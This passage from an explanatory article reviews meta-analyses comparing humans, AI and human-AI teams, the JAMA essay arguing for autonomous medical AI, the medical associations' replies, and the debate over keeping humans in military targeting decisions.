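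The researchers also left out legal checks, current targeting procedures and human oversight. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that an evaluation of military targeting has to include these, because a model that does acceptably in a fixed test may behave very differently when staff have thousands of outputs to process. Vals tested the AI alone. To find out whether AI would have helped Centcom, researchers would have to give officers the same outdated file, let only some of them use the AI, and count how many in each group noticed the school.

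## Whether the human should stay in the decision

In most of the medical trials, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but no better than the AI alone, and often worse. If this holds generally, giving a person the final decision may lead to worse decisions than using the AI alone. Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments to find out how general the pattern is. Some doctors and investors now argue that medicine should start removing the person from the decision.

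### A hundred experiments pooled

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

The researchers put these different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it. Some experiments reported several results from the same participants, so the statistical model treated those results as related. It also allowed the true effect to differ between experiments.

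| Human with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the human alone and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. In one experiment, repeated on different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

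Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The split may also have a simpler cause, which is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Suppose the doctor in the example of 100 cases were right in 90 and the AI in 75. The doctor could match the better of the two by ignoring every suggestion, and would do better still with each error the AI helped to correct. In the original example, where the AI was stronger, each time the doctor wrongly overruled the AI, they lost a case that it alone would have got right.

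Medical studies considered separately show much the same pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more from seeing the AI's output at the same time as the case than from seeing it afterwards. This is evidence against making doctors commit to an answer first, although Everett and colleagues found no detectable difference in overall scores when they randomized the order.

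Most of these experiments predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) therefore built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running analysis. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers test the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

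### What an average leaves open

Both averages cover only the human-AI pairings that researchers have tested. Typically, the AI and the person each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the interval was wide (−0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

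The results also varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation in how human-AI teams compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular hospital or headquarters.

Some designs combine human and AI judgments so that no one person has to decide whom to trust. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models gave for over 2,100 vignettes. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes. To copy this, a hospital would have to collect several opinions on each patient, which may be worthwhile only for difficult cases.

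A less accurate AI might also help more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a doctor's own judgment is right 75% of the time, whatever the AI says, and the doctor always follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By the paper's formula, the final decision would be right about 85% of the time with an AI that is 85% accurate but scores only 60% on this measure. With an AI that is 80% accurate and scores 90%, it would be right about 89% of the time, because the doctor can better tell when to overrule the AI.

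This assumes that the doctor uses the confidence scores perfectly and that the cases that are hard for the AI are not also hard for the doctor. Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, and those whose AI gave more informative confidence scores did better. But in the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Confidence scores probably help only when they help predict the AI's errors and people know how to use them.

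### When the two make different mistakes

Often nobody knows how good an AI system is at a task, because the model is new or the right answers arrive late. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the AI's estimates. If the person knew exactly how the estimates related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, to be sure of benefiting, the person needs a rule for using the estimates that beats their own judgement for every quality of AI they consider possible.

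Such a rule exists if the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the person's. Errors are opposite, or negatively correlated, if the AI tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed gain exists only when

γ < δ × n,

where γ is the largest overlap in errors the person thinks possible, δ is the weakest link between the AI's estimate and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. (Both γ and δ are covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together.) If δ is 0.4 and a quarter of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.1. For a better judge, with a tenth of the variation due to noise, it must be below 0.04. The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the gap between the two sides, so for the first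 judge, moving γ from 0 to −0.1 would quadruple it.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of social science experiments. They also tried prompts meant to make the models think less like humans, such as asking for contrarian reasoning. The correlation turned negative in one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, combining human and AI forecasts reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

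So the favourable condition seems to be rare, at least in forecasting, and the study has no medical or military data. But a partnership can be useful without it. In the example of 100 cases, the doctor and the AI are wrong on the same case twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent, yet a doctor who judged every disagreement correctly would still make fewer errors than either alone. That gain depends on judging individual cases well, which a doctor facing an unfamiliar AI can't count on doing.

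### The case for AI without a supervising doctor

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor supervising it will tend to make care worse. They think AI will probably be ready to work alone on real cases in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

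The evidence for the first step is broad, but most of it comes from artificial tests. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. Doctors judging 159 simulated consultations rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the larger set of cases used to test this system was selected for extreme difficulty, and that the doctors were generalists.

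The example closest to ordinary care is a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is a much narrower task than diagnosing why a patient is short of breath.

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim that supervision makes things worse on the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers another explanation, which is that people who are legally and morally responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and simply approving the AI's answer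 feels wrong to them.

Both reviews support the claim as a description of past experiments. In the 2024 analysis, where the AI was better than people, people with AI did worse than the AI alone but considerably better than people without it (g = 0.74). A hospital that gives its doctors a good AI system should therefore expect better care than it provides now. The shortfall is only in comparison with a service that works without doctors, which hardly any hospital has tested.

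Emanuel reasoned in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will introduce errors more often than they find them. The earlier example of an AI that is right in 98 of 100 cases shows how this can happen. But some errors may be more harmful than others. If a doctor removes 5 errors and adds 10, patients still gain as long as the removed errors are on average more than twice as harmful as the added ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also allow for human involvement where people can prevent rare but very harmful errors.

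Current systems are also some way short of 99.9% accuracy, since even the safest one that Wu and colleagues tested sometimes gave advice that risked severe harm. When an AI makes more errors, a doctor who catches a given share of them can wrongly change more of its correct answers and still improve accuracy overall.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge most of the weak points. Few of the studies took place in real care, language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and some recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance on cases with unusual features. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the claim of superiority "remains unproven". Emanuel replied to Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment prevents real-world trials. That is a fair point, but researchers could do a good deal before those rules are settled.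 They could run an AI system silently alongside ordinary care, record its decisions without acting on them, and compare its decisions and the doctors' with what later turns out to be wrong with the patients.

Two of the *JAMA* essay's four authors stand to profit if its argument succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to want independent trials, though they do not refute the argument. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla disclosed an investment in a start-up co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. So at least one company with a stake in the argument still uses the arrangement that the *JAMA* essay predicts AI will surpass.

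### How the medical associations answered

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), responded in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he doubted patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that makes doctors responsible for weighing risks and for making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. Earlier in the year, the AMA had adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

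The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper two weeks after the essay but did not present it as a reply. The college's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) says that AI should support the doctor-patient relationship and preserve the doctor's judgement. The college had already said in 2024 that AI should not replace doctors' decisions.

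Neither body has produced evidence that a supervising doctor improves on a more accurate AI. Whyte's answer is mainly about what medicine is for. It can be right even if Emanuel is right about accuracy, because patients may need a doctor for reasons other than a correct diagnosis. But it doesn't show that a doctor has to check every AI reading. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, because it represents the doctors whose work is in question.

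### Reasons for a person besides accuracy

Someone has to answer for a harmful mistake. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that liability rules assume a supervising human and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Holding a doctor responsible is fair only if the doctor can realistically find the errors. A doctor with seconds to approve each AI decision would be blamed for mistakes nobody could catch in that time. Holding the hospital or the manufacturer liable might be fairer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

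Patients also have to consent to treatment, and the best choice depends on what they value. Two people with the same cancer and prognosis may reasonably choose differently if one wants every chance of a longer life and the other dreads months in hospital. Patients could tell an AI system what they want, but many may prefer to discuss it with a person. A doctor can have that conversation without redoing the AI's reading of the scan.

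A person may also have information the software lacks, such as the patient's history in the chest X-ray experiment. This advantage shrinks as hospitals connect AI to more records, although a doctor at the bedside may still notice that a patient is frightened, confused or hiding something.

People need to be able to stop an AI system even when its average performance is excellent. A software update can introduce the same error in every hospital that uses the system, whereas one doctor's bad habit harms only their own patients. Hospitals therefore need people who monitor the overall results and can switch the system off, as well as staff who can work without it. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks.

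Most of these reasons support keeping people in charge of the service and in contact with patients, but they give much weaker support to requiring a person to approve every output.

### Why medicine can check and armies often cannot

The argument for removing the doctor depends on AI alone being reliably better, which hospitals can test. A screening programme learns within about two years which women with clear results went on to develop cancer. Independent researchers can examine the records, and a trial can stop if patients do worse. Errors therefore tend to come to light, although nobody can tell which detected cancers were harmless.

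In war, the side that chose a target often controls the evidence about whether the choice was right. The public still does not know what the commander near Barisha knew about the men in the vehicle, and outsiders can't repeat the internal check behind the 90% figure for Lavender. The school in Minab is unusual because satellite images showed what the building was.

If military analysts record everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, a model trained or tested on those records will look more accurate than it is, even to the army that collected them. Opponents also hide, use decoys and change their habits once they learn what the software looks for, so last year's accuracy may not predict this year's well. A person on a target list also cannot consent, question the evidence or ask for a second opinion.

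### American policy on the use of force

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define one appropriate level or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon and which kinds of target it may attack.

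The 2023 version of the directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised ones that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The directive concerns weapons, so its reviews would not normally cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to people. When an officer approves such a recommendation in seconds, a human is still formally part of the decision, even if the officer has checked very little.

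### Should armies remove the human?

The usual argument for removing the human from the decision is speed. A crew may not have time to read the screen before it must respond to an incoming missile, and a drone that loses its radio link can't receive human approval. An army that requires such approval could also lose to one that doesn't.

Machines might make fewer mistakes caused by fear. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot has no need to shoot first to protect itself. He added that it could avoid scenario fulfillment, citing the Vincennes as an example. That case only partly supports him, because an automatic system that treated every aircraft that didn't answer warnings as hostile might also have fired. In the Tornado case, the Patriot system made the first mistake.

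Many arguments against removing the human concern responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon truly chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor its commander can fairly be blamed for a war crime it commits. One answer is that a commander remains responsible for deciding to use a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict. Human approval has not guaranteed accountability either, since nobody was disciplined after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

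Automatic weapons could also turn a mistake into a larger conflict. If two sides' systems respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm may lead to several rounds of fire before anyone with authority understands what has happened. Waiting for a human to decide can be a safeguard, even if the person is no better than the machine at recognizing a missile.

The strength of the case for keeping a human in the decision depends on the target. An incoming ballistic missile has a distinctive path, leaves almost no time to respond and carries nobody, so automatic defence is easier to justify, provided that the airspace is clear of friendly aircraft. Deciding whether a man is a militant or whether a building is still a barracks relies on intelligence that may be old or wrong, and no public evidence shows that AI alone does this better than trained people with time to check. The poor human checks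 in Gaza and before the Minab strike are not evidence that it does, because without them the same wrong entries would still have been used to choose targets, with one fewer chance for someone to notice the errors.
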